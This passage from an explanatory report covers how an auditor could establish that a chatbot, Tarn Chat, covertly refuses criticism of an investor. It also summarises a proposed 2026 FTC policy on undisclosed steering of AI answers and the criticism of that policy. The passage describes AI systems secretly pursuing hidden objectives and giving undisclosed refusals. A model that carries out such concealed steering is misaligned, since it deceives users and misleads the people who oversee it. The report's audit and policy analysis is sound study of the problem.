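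| 1 to 5: someone intended the restriction and did not disclose it | "Tarn deliberately restricted criticism of Merrow and did not tell its users." | All of the above, plus the document or statement that shows intent, how the auditor authenticated it, and Tarn's reply |

Every version should also list the controls that failed. Suppose one of five other developers' models refused criticism of Merrow somewhat more often than criticism of other investors. Omitting that result would make the gap look unique to Tarn. If including it cuts that ratio from 5 to 2.5, the final probability falls from 96 to 92 percent. Omitting whole checks is worse. If an auditor runs ten checks and reports only the four that supported the suspicion, the published ratios mean very little.

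### What intent and concealment add

The 96 percent is the probability that a restriction exists, whether or not it is deliberate. A filter written to protect Merrow and a filter for market rumours that blocks Merrow's name by mistake could produce the same refusals on every check, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1. If the auditor believes that four in five such restrictions are deliberate, the probability of a deliberate one is about 77 percent (0.96 × 0.8), but the tests provide no evidence for the four-in-five figure.

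Documents can show whether the refusals are deliberate. A line in the system prompt telling the model not to criticise Merrow would settle most of that question, though it would not show who approved the instruction. Tarn's reaction is weaker evidence, because if the refusals stop the day after the auditor asks about them, Tarn may have removed a deliberate rule or fixed an accidental fault.

Concealment is easier to check, because the auditor can compare the chatbot's behaviour with what Tarn has told its users. Concealment can also have legal consequences. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement would apply the ban on deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act to companies that secretly steer their AI systems' answers.

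*FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, quotes the proposed policy's central sentence, which covers companies that push their systems' answers "toward unexpected objectives" at the expense of the goals that users chose or could fairly assume. The FTC considers such companies likely to deceive people unless they give adequate disclaimers.

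In the FTC's view, AI companies' advertising has led consumers to expect the best answer that technology and resources allow, so a company that secretly aims for something else breaks a promise. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing that the FTC cites, including xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a sentence deep in the terms of service may not be enough. By the same logic, the system card paragraph about Claude Fable 5's covert limit might not have been enough.

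The FTC's announcement (2026) focused on "undisclosed ideological objectives". One example in the proposal is a model secretly trained to correct what its developer sees as historical injustices in the facts. Another concerns a Colorado law that can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes, which the FTC fears will push them to distort answers. But according to Reed Smith, the FTC also names profit as a possible motive, so protecting an investor would seem to count as an undisclosed objective too.

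The most detailed criticism of the FTC's proposed policy statement comes from Sayyed (2026), a former director of the agency's policy planning office, in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. Sayyed agrees that undisclosed steering can deceive consumers but argues that the FTC assumes rather than proves that they read a specific promise into slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner." Sayyed considers these slogans ordinary advertising exaggeration and says the FTC would need surveys or similar evidence to show otherwise. The FTC also cites a figure that over 90 percent of users accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed points out that this may show that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how companies train the models.

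A second problem is deciding what an accurate answer is. Sayyed would limit the policy to things someone can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to use. The Grok instruction would be a good candidate under that test. A refusal to write a leaflet criticising Merrow would be harder to judge, because there is no single correct leaflet, although leaving a court ruling out of a factual summary would be easier.

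Sayyed also objects that the FTC exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why consumers would expect those but not other undisclosed aims. A user who gets an undisclosed safety refusal also doesn't get what they asked for, so the exemption needs evidence about what users expect. The auditor faces the same kind of problem with general caution.

Other critics worry about the government judging answers at all. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, say that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), Arnold & Porter, another law firm, expects companies to argue that designing a model involves editorial judgments protected by the First Amendment. The firm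 thinks the FTC would reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment doesn't protect.

The FTC also argues that federal law overrides state laws that would require a company to deceive consumers. Sayyed answers that a company could satisfy both laws by obeying Colorado's and telling its users that it does.

Some supporters want the policy to go further. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that companies should tell users when an answer relies heavily on media controlled by hostile states. Such a disclosure would cover slants that a model picked up from its training text, which may not come from any constraint on its answers.

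The comment period on the FTC's proposed policy statement closed on 31 July 2026, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would not be binding. *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), a commentary by a third law firm, BCLP, calls policy statements the FTC's least binding tool and notes that all but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. The exception is a case about exaggerated claims for a customer service chatbot, which did not involve ideological steering.

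A case against Tarn under the proposal would need the first four steps of the claim and part of the fifth. Steps 1 and 2 would show that Tarn Chat treats Merrow differently. Step 3 matters because the FTC does not treat errors caused by technical limits as deceptive in themselves, so Tarn could defend itself by showing that its model had too little information about Merrow. Step 4 matters because the FTC accepts that AI systems serve several aims at once, often in ways that users expect, so Tarn could argue that its chatbot gives cautious answers about every company in court.

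For step 5, the case would need evidence that Tarn designed the steering. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the FTC's target as systems that companies intentionally design to pursue undisclosed aims, so a tendency the model picked up by accident would probably fall outside the policy. Tarn's reason for the design wouldn't matter, because motive is irrelevant to deception under existing law. The FTC would have to show that Tarn hadn't disclosed the restriction clearly enough, but not that Tarn wanted to hide it.

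The FTC would also have to show that Tarn's marketing led reasonable users to expect uncensored answers about Merrow, and that the restriction was likely to affect their decisions about the product. Evidence for both would have to come from Tarn's advertising and its users, because testing the chatbot can't reveal what people expected of it.
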